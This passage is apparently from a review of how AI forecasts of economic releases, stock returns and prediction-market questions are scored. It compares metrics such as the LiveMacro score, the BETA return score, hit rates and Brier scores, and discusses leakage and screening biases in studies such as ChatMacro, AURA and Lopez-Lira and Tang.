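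Suppose the consensus for inflation is 3.0%, one unit of surprise is 0.1 points, and an agent estimates 3.1%. The agent's implied market move is −0.11%, while the consensus implies no move. If futures fall by 0.20%, the agent's squared error is 0.09² = 0.0081 and the consensus's is 0.20² = 0.04. If futures rise by 0.20%, the agent's squared error is 0.31² = 0.0961, so it does worse than the consensus. Adding up the errors over all releases gives

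LiveMacro score = (consensus error − agent error) / (consensus error + agent error).

The score is 1 for perfect predictions of the market, 0 for a tie with the consensus and negative for anything worse.

The *directional score* is the share of the agent's implied market moves that were in the right direction, weighted by magnitude. A coin flip would average 0.5. The *betting score* is the average return on simulated one-dollar bets, placed every hour on the range containing the agent's latest estimate. If that range is priced at 11 cents, a winning one-dollar bet pays back about nine dollars.

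### GPT-5 leads on two scores and loses money on a third

The table shows the results of the main test, with the LiveMacro score also converted into squared error relative to the consensus. The last column covers only bets on consumer price inflation for February and March 2026.

| Forecaster | LiveMacro score | Squared error compared with the consensus | Directional score | Return on inflation bets |
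|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 0.8% lower | 0.572 | −40% |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 | – | – | +44% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 6% higher | 0.388 | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 6% higher | 0.430 | −72% |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | 27% higher | 0.50–0.57 | – |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 28% higher | 0.567 | +11% |

GPT-5 ranks first on both size and direction, although its lead over the consensus is well within the margin of error. The other models rank differently on the two measures. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are close to the consensus on squared error but worse than a coin flip on direction. Qwen3-80B and ARIMA have much larger squared errors but get the direction right at least half the time, weighted by the size of the move.

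A trader who bought or sold one unit of futures before each release would have earned 13% of the total market movement, before costs, by following Qwen3-80B and lost 22% by following Qwen3-235B. She would therefore choose Qwen3-80B, even though it has the worst squared error in the table. Leitch and Tanner described this kind of conflict in interest-rate forecasts.

Claude's good ranking on squared error depends on using only the last estimate before each release. When Zhao and colleagues instead used the median of the estimates from the day before, Claude's score fell from −0.029 to −0.132, below ARIMA, and Qwen3-235B moved narrowly ahead of GPT-5.

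GPT-5's lead also depends on a few indicators. Inflation contributed +0.0088 to its score and the ISM manufacturing survey +0.0093, so the other fourteen indicators together lowered it. Inflation was the average agent's biggest weakness, mainly because the consensus was so accurate, missing by no more than 0.1 percentage points in four of the five months.

GPT-5's inflation bets lost money even though its last estimate for March, 3.3%, was exactly right. It lost $86.50 of the $128 it staked on the March figure because it had bet on ranges that were too low for many hours. The LiveMacro score counts only the last estimate, while the betting score includes the bets from every hour.

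The betting score also ignores how close a losing estimate was. First-quarter GDP growth was 2.0%, and the winning range was 2.0–2.5%. An estimate of 2.4% would have won and one of 1.9% would have lost, although 1.9% was closer. On unemployment, the Bloomberg consensus lost every bet despite small errors, while Claude, the worst agent on inflation, earned the highest return. Zhao and colleagues describe the hourly bets as independent, but all 1,423 of GPT-5's bets in one GDP window depended on a single published number. These bets show how its estimate changed over time, but they test its forecasting skill on only one release.

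The direction of a prediction can be judged relative to zero, the previous month or the consensus, so an evaluator who reports a hit rate has to say which comparison it uses. In March 2026 retail sales rose by 1.7%, above the consensus of 1.4%. All four agents predicted a rise of between 0.4% and 0.6%. They were right that sales would rise, but wrong about the direction of the surprise, because their estimates were below the consensus.

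### How size and direction combine

Zhao and colleagues derive a formula that shows how an agent can beat the consensus. Let Y be the actual market move at a release and Q the move implied by the agent's estimate. The *position size* κ compares the size of the predicted moves with the size of the actual ones, and the *directional alignment* φ is their correlation, calculated without subtracting the averages:

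κ = √(ΣQ² / ΣY²) and φ = ΣQY / √(ΣQ² × ΣY²).

The consensus predicts no move, so its squared error is ΣY². The agent's squared error is

Σ(Y − Q)² = ΣY² − 2ΣQY + ΣQ² = ΣY² × (1 − 2κφ + κ²).

Substituting both into the LiveMacro score and cancelling ΣY² gives

score = (2κφ − κ²) / (2 − 2κφ + κ²).

The denominator is positive unless the agent and the consensus are both perfect, so the score is positive when 2κφ is greater than κ². For any agent that departs from the consensus, this simplifies to **κ < 2φ**. The agent's squared error is lowest at **κ = φ**, where the score is φ²/(2 − φ²). An agent with an alignment of 0.25 should therefore shrink its predicted moves to about a quarter of the size of the actual ones.

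If φ is zero or negative, any departure from the consensus lowers the score, and shrinking the predictions only reduces the loss. If φ is positive, shrinking the predictions enough always produces a positive score. κ < 2φ is also the condition under which the trader in the previous section who bought F units when the forecast was F makes a profit after the cost of risk.

Zhao and colleagues calculated κ and φ in a second test, which covered releases from 9 July to 7 August 2026. They compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, the same agent with a financial-analysis plug-in, and a team of Claude agents. In the team, one agent researched each figure, another checked it independently, and a third reconciled the two estimates. They also tested the GPT-5 search agent on the same releases. Actual surprises averaged 0.62 units.

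| Agent | Average size of predicted surprise | Surprises with the correct sign | κ | φ | LiveMacro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Claude agent | 0.97 | 38% | 0.34 | −0.08 | −0.080 |
| Claude with plug-in | 0.80 | 31% | 0.31 | −0.03 | −0.055 |
| Claude team | 0.26 | 54% | 0.10 | +0.25 | +0.020 |
| GPT-5 search agent | 0.81 | 54% | – | – | −0.118 |

For the team, 2κφ is 0.05 and κ² is 0.01, so the score is 0.04/1.96 = +0.020. With the same alignment, the team would have earned its best score, +0.032, at a κ of 0.25. It would have tied with the consensus at 0.50 and scored −0.26 at 1. By this calculation the team was slightly too cautious, but one month of data is too little to estimate φ precisely. If the team's true alignment were 0.05, a κ of 0.10 would break even.

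The team may be cautious because it reconciles two independent estimates, which tends to produce a number between them. That number is often closer to the consensus than the more extreme estimate.

The GPT-5 agent got the sign of the surprise right as often as the team but scored well below the consensus. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that its predicted surprises were about three times as large as the team's, but size alone can't explain the gap. With the team's alignment of 0.25, GPT-5 would have needed a κ of 0.82, eight times the team's, to score −0.118. The Claude agent with the plug-in predicted surprises of almost the same average size as GPT-5's, and its κ was 0.31. With that κ, GPT-5's alignment would have to be about −0.28 to produce the same score.

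The two agents can have the same 54% hit rate and very different alignments because the hit rate counts every surprise equally. Alignment gives more weight to large predictions, large market moves and indicators that matter to investors. An agent that is right about existing home sales and wrong about inflation can have a respectable hit rate but a negative φ.

The formula also helps explain the results of the main test, although Zhao and colleagues don't give κ or φ for it. If Qwen3-80B's alignment was positive, as its directional score suggests, its κ must have been above 0.53. If Claude's alignment was negative, its κ must have been below 0.25. In that case, the size of Qwen3-80B's predictions would have worsened its result, while staying closer to the consensus would have limited the damage to Claude's.

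### The problem with adding up errors

The sixteen indicators have different units, so ranking the agents by the sum of their squared errors would be simpler but would give some indicators far more weight than others. An agent that missed home sales by 50,000, when the unit is thousands, would add 2,500 to its total, while missing inflation by a full percentage point, a terrible error, would add only 1.

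Zhao and colleagues calculated how much each indicator contributes to a total of squared errors. They also tried dividing each error by the indicator's average absolute value before squaring it. The table compares the results of both methods with the indicators' weights in the LiveMacro score, which depend on how strongly each indicator moves the stock market.

| Indicator | Share of raw squared error | Share of relative squared error | Market-based weight |
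|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | less than 0.01% | 0.12% | 33% |
| ISM manufacturing survey | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% | 28% |
| Payrolls | 16% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Producer prices | less than 0.01% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Existing home sales | 45.1% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

Payrolls and the four housing series account for more than 99.99% of the raw total, so a ranking based on it would barely reflect how well the agents estimated inflation or GDP. Dividing by the average value instead makes ordinary misses on producer prices look enormous, because monthly changes in those prices average only about 0.5%. The resulting ranking is also unstable, since removing each agent's worst release moves Qwen3-235B from fourth place to second.

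The market-based weights avoid these problems but concentrate the score on a few indicators, so it behaves as if there were about five equally weighted indicators instead of sixteen. This may suit a stock trader, but a builder who needs to know about housing starts would want very different weights. Dividing each error by the standard deviation of past surprises would remove the units without involving the stock market, though someone would still have to decide how much each indicator matters.

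Another option is to report the error for each indicator separately. *MACROCAST* (2026), which tests an AI model for economic time series, divides the model's root mean squared error on each indicator by that of a simple autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own recent values. A ratio below 1 means the AI model did better on that indicator, whatever the units. Readers can look up the indicators they care about, but they aren't told which model is better overall.

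### Few releases and a noisy target

Five months of data can't establish a reliable ranking. Fifteen monthly indicators and two quarterly GDP figures give at most 77 releases. Even if these were independent and moved the market equally, a directional score would have a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5's 0.572 would be 1.3 standard errors above a coin flip, and Qwen3-235B's 0.388 would be about two below. The real uncertainty is larger, because some figures come out at the same moment and a few large market moves account for much of the weight in the score.

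The 90% intervals that Zhao and colleagues publish for the main scores don't include this uncertainty. They show how the scores would vary with different estimates of the market's sensitivity to each indicator, but keep the live releases fixed. GPT-5's score fell from +0.004 in the main test to −0.118 in the summer, which gives a better idea of how much a new set of releases can change a score.

The summer test was even smaller. Each monthly indicator comes out about once in a 30-day period, so the gap between hit rates of 54% and 38% amounts to two or three releases. The team led the single Claude agent by 0.10 on the LiveMacro score, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to +0.21.

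Stock returns are also a noisy way to grade an economic estimate. Stocks may rise after bad inflation news for unrelated reasons, and an agent that correctly predicted the news would then lose points. If surprises explain a fifth of the variation in returns around releases, an agent that knew every published figure in advance would have a φ² of 0.2 and could score only about 0.11.

To check the effect of this noise, Zhao and colleagues also scored the agents on the market move that the actual surprise would normally cause. The team again beat the consensus, scoring +0.019, and this time its lead over the single Claude agent was statistically significant. The GPT-5 agent had done worse than the single Claude agent at predicting returns, but it did better on this measure, scoring −0.267 to the Claude agent's −0.404. Which of these two agents ranks higher depends on whether the target is the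 economic news or the market's reaction to it.

All the releases were American. AI agents might have more room to improve on professional forecasters in a country with less predictable inflation or a weaker consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the euro area next.

### Inflation forecasts before and after the training data ends

An older live test shows how misleading retrospective results can be. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model without internet access, to forecast inflation every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. They also asked it to "forecast" inflation for earlier months while ignoring later information. They averaged the estimates for each month and compared them with those from the Cleveland Fed's inflation model.

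| Target months | Squared error, GPT-4 Turbo | Squared error, Cleveland Fed | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 (retrospective, probably in the training data) | 0.217 | 0.098 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024 (retrospective, probably after the training data) | 0.230 | 0.018 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025 (live) | 0.080 | 0.011 | 54% | 15% |

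GPT-4 Turbo's squared error was much lower in the live test than in the first period, but inflation had also become calmer and easier to estimate. The model's squared error went from 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's to 7.3 times, and its share of wrong directions more than doubled. Here the hit rate shows the model's relative decline better than the raw squared error does, because it doesn't automatically improve when inflation moves less. Dividing the model's squared error by a good competitor's also shows the decline, while still taking the size of the errors into account.

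The live hit rates are based on only 13 monthly changes, of which GPT-4 Turbo got six right and the Cleveland Fed eleven. Alam and colleagues also use an unusual definition of direction, which is whether the estimate moved the same way from one month to the next as inflation did. A forecaster who was always two points too high could therefore get every direction right.

The retrospective forecasts contained a more specific sign of leakage. When GPT-4 Turbo forecast May 2022 inflation as of dates in May 2021, 17.5% of its answers were 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.5%.

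### French GDP with and without the pandemic

*LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth* (André, Bessec and Goulby, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the models that the Banque de France uses to estimate quarterly growth. The test was retrospective and covered 2010 to 2023. Excluding the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, the bank's models were more accurate than the language models, which had a root mean squared error of about 0.2 percentage points. With those years included, the error was about 1 point for the best language models and about 2.9 for the bank's two main models.

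Just eight of the 56 quarters reversed the ranking. They account for more than 99% of the total squared error of the bank's models, so the full-period comparison almost entirely measures accuracy during the pandemic. That may be useful to a government preparing for the next crisis, but it is little guide to accuracy in an ordinary quarter.

The language models also gave a probability that GDP would shrink, so an evaluator can check whether their directional forecasts are calibrated. These probabilities identified the quarters in which GDP fell by at least 0.1%, but were less successful with smaller declines.

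André and colleagues checked whether the language models had memorized the answers. The models' estimates were closer to the first published growth figures than to the later revisions, which the researchers take as evidence against leakage. But news reports concentrate on first releases, so a model that had memorized those reports would show the same pattern. The pandemic result is especially hard to interpret because the collapse of GDP in 2020 was among the most widely reported economic events in the models' training data.

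## Tests of AI forecasts of stock returns

An evaluator can compare an inflation forecast with the economists' consensus. The nearest equivalent for a share is its current price, which already reflects what investors expect, so a calibrated forecast of next week's return is usually close to zero. Actual returns are much larger in either direction, so a score that rewards matching their size can penalize calibrated forecasts.

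### The BETA sandbox and the AURA models

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score for both testing and training. Its test environment, BETA, gives a language model a company from the S&P 500 index, a decision date and a horizon of 1 to 126 trading days. The model can use 11 tools to look up prices, technical indicators, market rankings and news, all limited to what was available on the decision date. It then predicts the return.

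If the forecast p is zero or has the wrong sign, it scores zero. Otherwise its score against the actual return y is

100 × 2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|).

If a share rises by 5%, a forecast of +3% scores 75, +0.5% scores 18 and −1% scores 0. The average score is the hit rate multiplied by the *magnitude agreement*, which is the average score of the forecasts with the right sign.

Guo and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 3,807 historical tasks whose outcomes were known by the end of 2023. A teacher model given the outcomes wrote 4,420 demonstrations of how to research a share and reach a forecast. The researchers discarded 512 that revealed future information and 277 with unreasonable forecasting, and trained the models to imitate the rest. They then used reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward. Long investigations often exceeded the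 models' context window, so the researchers trained them to replace parts of their notes with summaries, with a small penalty when the notes grew too long. A separate estimate of the expected reward at each step helped identify which steps were useful.

The trained models are called AURA. The smaller one scored 47.0 after both training stages, 40.7 with imitation alone and 25.3 with reinforcement learning alone. The table covers 396 test tasks with decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026, except in the last column, which covers all 412 candidate tasks from the final four months. The momentum rule is a simple baseline that uses past price trends.

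| Forecaster | Hit rate | Magnitude agreement | Joint score | Median ratio of predicted to actual size | Joint score, all 412 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 60.0% | 70.0 | 42.0 | – | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.2% | 58.2 | 45.5 | 0.39 | 26.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.4% | 60.4 | 48.0 | 0.37 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6% | 64.2 | 52.4 | 0.44 | 19.3 |
| Untrained 8B | 65.1% | 36.8 | 24.0 | 0.14 | – |
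| AURA 8B | 72.1% | 65.2 | 47.0 | 0.79 | 25.9 |
| Untrained 30B | 67.9% | 40.3 | 27.4 | 0.18 | – |
| AURA 30B | 78.3% | 69.8 | 54.7 | 0.86 | 35.2 |

Training doubled the 30B model's score from 27.4 to 54.7. Its hit rate rose by 10 points and its magnitude agreement by 30. Guo and colleagues attribute 79% of the gain in score to magnitude.

The hit rates of around 80% come from tasks selected with knowledge of the outcome, so they don't show that these models can predict ordinary share prices. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if the evidence available on the decision date supported the move that followed, which removes cases such as good news followed by a fall. In the last test period, 130 of the 412 candidates passed this screen. AURA 30B scored 54.2 on those and 35.2 on all 412, so it averaged about 26 on the rejected tasks. AURA 8B scored below the momentum rule.

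The frontier models may also have memorized some outcomes from their training data. They were released between June and August 2026, after most or all of the decision dates. GLM-5.3 averaged about 64 in the first two test periods and 28 in the last, while the momentum rule stayed near 42. Memorized outcomes from the earlier periods would produce this pattern, though Guo and colleagues treat the decline as a weakness in forecasting.

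### A coin flip can score 33

Suppose a forecaster knows how volatile a share is but has no idea whether it will rise or fall. Her honest mean forecast is zero, which earns nothing in BETA. She can do better by flipping a coin for the sign and always stating the same size, a. If returns are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, her expected score is

50 × the average of 2 × min(a, |y|) / (a + |y|).

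This is highest when a is about 0.76σ, and her score is then 33. These figures were calculated for this reference, not taken from Guo and colleagues.

A second forecaster gets the direction right 58% of the time, for large and small moves alike. The average absolute return is 0.80σ, so the size of her honest mean forecast is (0.58 − 0.42) × 0.80σ = 0.13σ. The table comes from the same calculation and shows how each forecaster's score depends on the size she states.

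| Size of every forecast | Score with a coin-flip sign | Score with a 58% hit rate | Squared error with a 58% hit rate, compared with always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | the same |
| 0.13σ | 19 | 22 | 1.6% lower |
| 0.25σ | 26 | 30 | 0.1% lower |
| 0.75σ | 33 | 39 | 37% higher |
| 2σ | 25 | 29 | 349% higher |

If the skilled forecaster honestly reports her mean, she scores 22, while someone who knows nothing about direction can score 33. She can raise her score to 39 by reporting about six times her mean, but her squared error is then much worse than if she had always predicted zero.

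The coin flipper's magnitude agreement is 67, slightly above AURA 8B's and slightly below AURA 30B's. The momentum rule's is the highest in the table, at 70. A forecaster can therefore get a high magnitude agreement just by knowing how far a share typically moves. AURA 30B scores 35.2 on all 412 candidates, only two points more than the coin flipper. A real coin flipper would probably score less than 33, because she would have to estimate volatility and because extreme share returns are more common than a normal distribution implies.

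As a check, Guo and colleagues shuffled AURA 8B's forecasts among tasks with the same horizon, so that most shares received a forecast meant for another. The hit rate fell to 51.2%, close to a coin flip, but the joint score was still 28.3. Both untrained models scored lower, even though they got the direction right about two thirds of the time.

The shuffling also shows that AURA 8B had learned something about individual tasks, since it lowered the model's directional accuracy by 21 points and its joint score by 19. In another check, Guo and colleagues multiplied the untrained 8B model's forecasts by the constant that worked best on separate validation tasks. This raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6, and using a different constant for each horizon raised it to 34.2, well short of the trained model's 47.0. Training also raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual sizes from 0.06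 to 0.31, so it did more than make every forecast larger.

But neither check separates the ability to estimate a share's volatility from the ability to predict its next move. A better control would keep the untrained model's directions and set the size of each forecast to 0.75 times the share's standard deviation. Under the assumptions of the coin-flip calculation, the untrained 8B model would then score about 43, most of the way to AURA 8B's 47. GLM-5.3 would score about 54, level with AURA 30B. These figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the gain from training could come from better estimates of volatility.

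### Were the untrained models' forecasts too small?

Guo and colleagues list forecasts that are too small among the weaknesses of existing models. The frontier models' median ratio of predicted to actual return size ranged from 0.37 to 0.44. But some shrinking of forecasts toward zero is appropriate, and the right amount depends on the forecaster's skill.

If forecasts and returns are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation r, the median ratio for an honest mean forecast is r. When the forecast and the return are each divided by their own standard deviation, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution with location r and scale √(1 − r²), and the median of its absolute value is √(r² + 1 − r²) = 1. An honest forecast's standard deviation is r times that of the return, so the median ratio of the original values is r. Solving the formula from the trading-profit section, hit rate = ½ + arcsin(r)/π,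 for r then gives the right amount of shrinkage for each hit rate.

| Hit rate | Median ratio of an honest mean forecast |
|---|---|
| 52% | 0.06 |
| 55% | 0.16 |
| 58% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 65% | 0.45 |
| 78% | 0.77 |
| 82% | 0.84 |

On the screened tasks, the frontier models were right 78% to 82% of the time, and their forecasts were about half as large as they should have been. But the models had no way of knowing that these tasks excluded cases in which the evidence was misleading. On ordinary shares, their ratios of 0.37 to 0.44 would be right for a forecaster with a hit rate of 62% to 64%, which would be exceptional. If their true hit rate is 58%, their forecasts are too large. The untrained 8B and 30B models' ratios of 0.14 and 0.18 would be right for hit rates of about 55%, which is more realistic.

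AURA's ratios of 0.79 and 0.86 are appropriate only for a forecaster who is right about 80% of the time. If AURA 30B's hit rate on ordinary shares were 58%, its forecasts would be more than three times too large, and an investor who used them to size her positions would take far too much risk. Training could have caused this exaggeration in two ways. First, the score rewards large forecasts. Second, the training tasks were screened with hindsight, so the models learned from examples in which the evidence was nearly always right. Replacing the score with squared error would solve only the first problem.

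### How traders score a signal

Researchers who study trading signals pay less attention to the size of each forecast than to whether the highest-rated shares later outperform the rest. A common measure is the *information coefficient*, the correlation between the ratings and later returns, usually calculated on ranks. It is typically tiny. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.011 for one of its AI agents, rising to 0.05 in 2025. *RICE-Alpha* (2026), which tests another stock-forecasting agent, reports a statistically significant 0.035 for US shares.

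A correlation of 0.035 corresponds to a hit rate of about 51%, but it can be valuable to someone who makes many bets. By the earlier formula, a one-unit trade earns 0.028σ on average. Spreading the money over 100 independent trades leaves the average return unchanged and divides its standard deviation by ten. A trader who did this every week would have an annual *Sharpe ratio* (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation) of about 2, which is excellent. In practice, shares tend to move together, so 100 trades reduce risk by much less.

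The most direct measure is the profit from a *long-short portfolio*, which buys the shares with the best ratings and bets against those with the worst. Profit depends on how much the trader gains from correct forecasts, how much she loses from incorrect ones, and what she pays to trade. The table shows three invented signals.

| Signal | Hit rate | Average gain when right | Average loss when wrong | Profit per trade | Profit after costs of 0.2% |
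|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45% | 3% | 1.5% | +0.525% | +0.325% |
| Y | 60% | 1% | 2% | −0.2% | −0.4% |
| Z | 55% | 1% | 1% | +0.1% | −0.1% |

The break-even hit rate is (loss + cost) / (gain + loss), which is 38% for X, 73% for Y and 60% for Z. The magnitude-weighted hit rate correctly ranks X first, at 62%, and Y last, at 43%, but it doesn't show that costs make Z unprofitable.

BETA's score could easily rank Y above X. If both signals predicted the exact size of every move whose direction they predicted correctly, X would score 45 and Y would score 60. Every prediction in the wrong direction scores zero, whether it would have cost the trader 0.1% or 20%.

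### A 93% hit rate that nobody could trade on

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. The October 2025 revision covers 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, a period after the model's training data ends. In a simulated portfolio, they bought the shares with good news and sold short those with bad news.

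For overnight news, the portfolio's return from the previous close to the next opening was positive on 93% of days. This shows that GPT-4 understands how investors react to news, but nobody could have earned that return, because it required trading before the news came out. The relevant result for a trader is that a portfolio that traded at the opening price made money on 58% of days, with an average return of 0.34% a day and a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs.

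These hit rates are the share of days on which the whole portfolio made money, so they aren't comparable with the share of individual stocks called correctly. Portfolios with the same hit rate can also differ in profit. Those based on GPT-3.5 and on DistilBART-MNLI, a much smaller language model, both had a hit rate of 56%, but the GPT-3.5 portfolio earned 0.29% a day and the DistilBART portfolio 0.14%. Lopez-Lira and Tang explain that the GPT-3.5 portfolio's high return came mainly from selling short only about six stocks a day, which also made it riskier. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.66, compared with 1.26 for the DistilBART portfolio.

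Trading costs matter more than any of these differences. The GPT-4 portfolio's daily turnover was about 190% of its value. If buying and later selling a share costs 0.1%, trading costs take 0.19 percentage points from the daily return of 0.34% and lower the Sharpe ratio to 1.29. At 0.2%, they take 0.38 points, so the strategy loses money.

The effect was also much stronger among small companies, whose shares are harder to trade. It faded over time, with the Sharpe ratio before costs falling from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors' growing use of language models may have made prices react faster, but a decline in one strategy over less than three years can't establish the cause.

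### Returns, skill and luck in later tests

A signal can be profitable even if its overall correlation with returns is close to zero. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) used an AI model with web search to rate about 1,000 large US companies every trading night from April 2025 to January 2026. Across nearly 156,000 ratings, the correlation with the next day's return was 0.00. But a portfolio of the 20 top-rated shares gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. The lowest-rated shares did not do significantly worse than expected.

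The two results are compatible because the top 20 are only 2% of the shares. If they beat the others by 0.18% a day and daily returns have a standard deviation of 3%, this adds only about 0.003 to the correlation. A measure of average accuracy across all shares can miss skill concentrated in a few of them.

It is less clear how much skill the model had. Chen and Pu measure it by *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks. They report an alpha of 0.184% a day and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43 in their abstract, but 0.334% and 3.23 in their tables. The estimated market exposure of around 0.3 is also surprisingly low for large growth companies. Chen and Pu measure returns from one opening to the next, whereas the standard market and style returns run from close to close. If they used the standard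 series, the mismatch would understate the portfolio's exposure and, in a rising market, overstate its alpha. Trading costs are less of a concern because bid-ask spreads were only about 0.02%, although the portfolio replaced 57% of its shares each day.

A higher hit rate came with lower returns in a live ten-month test on the 35 companies in Spain's main stock index. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, asked four AI systems to rate each company's chance of beating the index, then simulated buying the top five and selling short the bottom five. With a simple question, ChatGPT's predictions were right for 56.9% of companies, but its portfolio trailed the index by 0.7% a month. When people reviewed and corrected its reasoning, its predictions were right for 54.3%, but its portfolio beat the index by 3.0% a month.

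The hit rate fell while the return rose partly because the hit rate counts all 35 companies and the portfolio holds only ten. The fall was only nine predictions out of 350, which could easily be chance. The higher return is also weak evidence, since it comes from ten months and from one of 12 combinations of AI system and method. The reviewers were told to use only information from before each month began, but they sometimes finished after the first trading day, when the simulated portfolio had already bought its shares, so hindsight could have influenced their reviews.

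Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran a larger test with six newer models. Replaying past markets allowed the test to repeat the same period many times, but some outcomes may have been in the models' training data. The agents traded 56 large US companies in 91 runs covering the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Half of their decisions beat holding the index over the next five days, the proportion expected by chance. None of the runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In the median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return.

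Luck could also change the ranking of the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Rankings based on a single stock are even less reliable. In the live test reported in *When Agents Trade* (2025), one trading agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22% depending on which language model it used.

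Wang also shows how a small timing error can make a trading signal look profitable. Wang tested a rule of buying shares after good earnings news and selling them short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because this treated an evening headline as known at that afternoon's close. It lost 0.07% per trade when Wang allowed trades only at the first opening after publication.

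The five models that traded regularly all favored shares with positive news, but the news score's correlation with the next week's return was only 0.004. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of the headlines' tone had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's return, and a cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the profit. These low correlations fit Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that the effect is weaker in large companies. They don't rule out Chen and Pu's result, because Chen and Pu's model could search the web and choose from many more companies every day.

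Most tests with real money so far have been in cryptocurrencies. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) found that none of the methods it deployed beat the market. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports a similar outcome from a contest that ended in November 2025.

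## Yes-or-no forecasts scored by accuracy, calibration and betting returns

Unlike a share price, the price of a prediction market contract roughly indicates the chance of an outcome. The contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 28 cents amounts to a forecast of about 28%. On such yes-or-no questions, an evaluator can use the same forecasts to compute a model's accuracy (hit rate), Brier score, calibration error and the money it would have made by betting.

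### Four forecasters on 1,000 questions

Suppose 280 of 1,000 questions resolve "yes". One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 28%. A third sorts the questions into 500 at 10%, 300 at 30% and 200 at 70%, and the events in each group happen at exactly the stated rate. A fourth uses the same groups but gives more extreme forecasts of 0%, 10% and 90%.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
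|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 72% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Always 28% | 72% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sorts the questions | 80% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Sorts and exaggerates | 80% | 0.15 | 0.175 |

Accuracy does not detect exaggerated probabilities. Calibration error gives the same score to the forecaster who always says 28% and the one who separates likely from unlikely events and reports honest probabilities. It also ranks the first above the exaggerator, even though the exaggerator knows far more. The Brier score ranks all three correctly, but always saying 28% scores 0.20, which a reader may mistake for skill when comparing it with the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

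An average Brier score also depends heavily on the close questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 close questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 questions about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the close questions averages 0.125. A second forecaster, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves on the close questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better (lower) average of 0.099. If the rare events are bank failures, a regulator would much prefer the first forecaster.

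Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, and using accuracy only as a sanity check. If a system does better on all three, they would then measure its advantage over other forecasters, for example by its profits in a market.

### Bad questions and wrong answers

None of these scores can be trusted if the recorded outcomes are wrong. The US exchange Kalshi listed a market on the top AI model of April 2026, but Gu and colleagues point out that its rules didn't name the leaderboard that would decide the outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for an AI system that used web search to resolve computer-generated questions.

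If the evaluator records a share η of outcomes the wrong way round, an event with probability p is recorded as a "yes" with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. With 5% of outcomes wrong, an event that is 99% likely is recorded as a "yes" 94.1% of the time, so a forecaster gets the best expected result under a proper score by reporting 94.1%. Reporting the true 99% raises the expected penalty per question by only 0.0024 under the Brier score, but by 0.057 under the log score, from 0.224 to 0.281.

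Paleka and colleagues calculate how a forecaster should cap her forecasts when some outcomes are recorded wrongly, assuming that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that capping is the only adjustment she can make. If a share η of outcomes is wrong, she gets the best expected log score by keeping her forecasts between 2η/(1 + 2η) and one minus that. When η is 5%, the limits are 9% and 91%, and capping reduces her average penalty of 0.55 by only 0.005. Wrong outcomes are a more serious problem in a set of questions with many near-certainties.

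Retrospective tests have a different weakness, because the question can give away its answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, as people might have asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could know the answer in 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark and at least 10% in another.

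Questions written from news reports are often easier still, because reporters mostly write about things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions and gave it no articles to consult. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither accuracy nor the Brier score distinguishes this kind of success from foresight.

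### AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench

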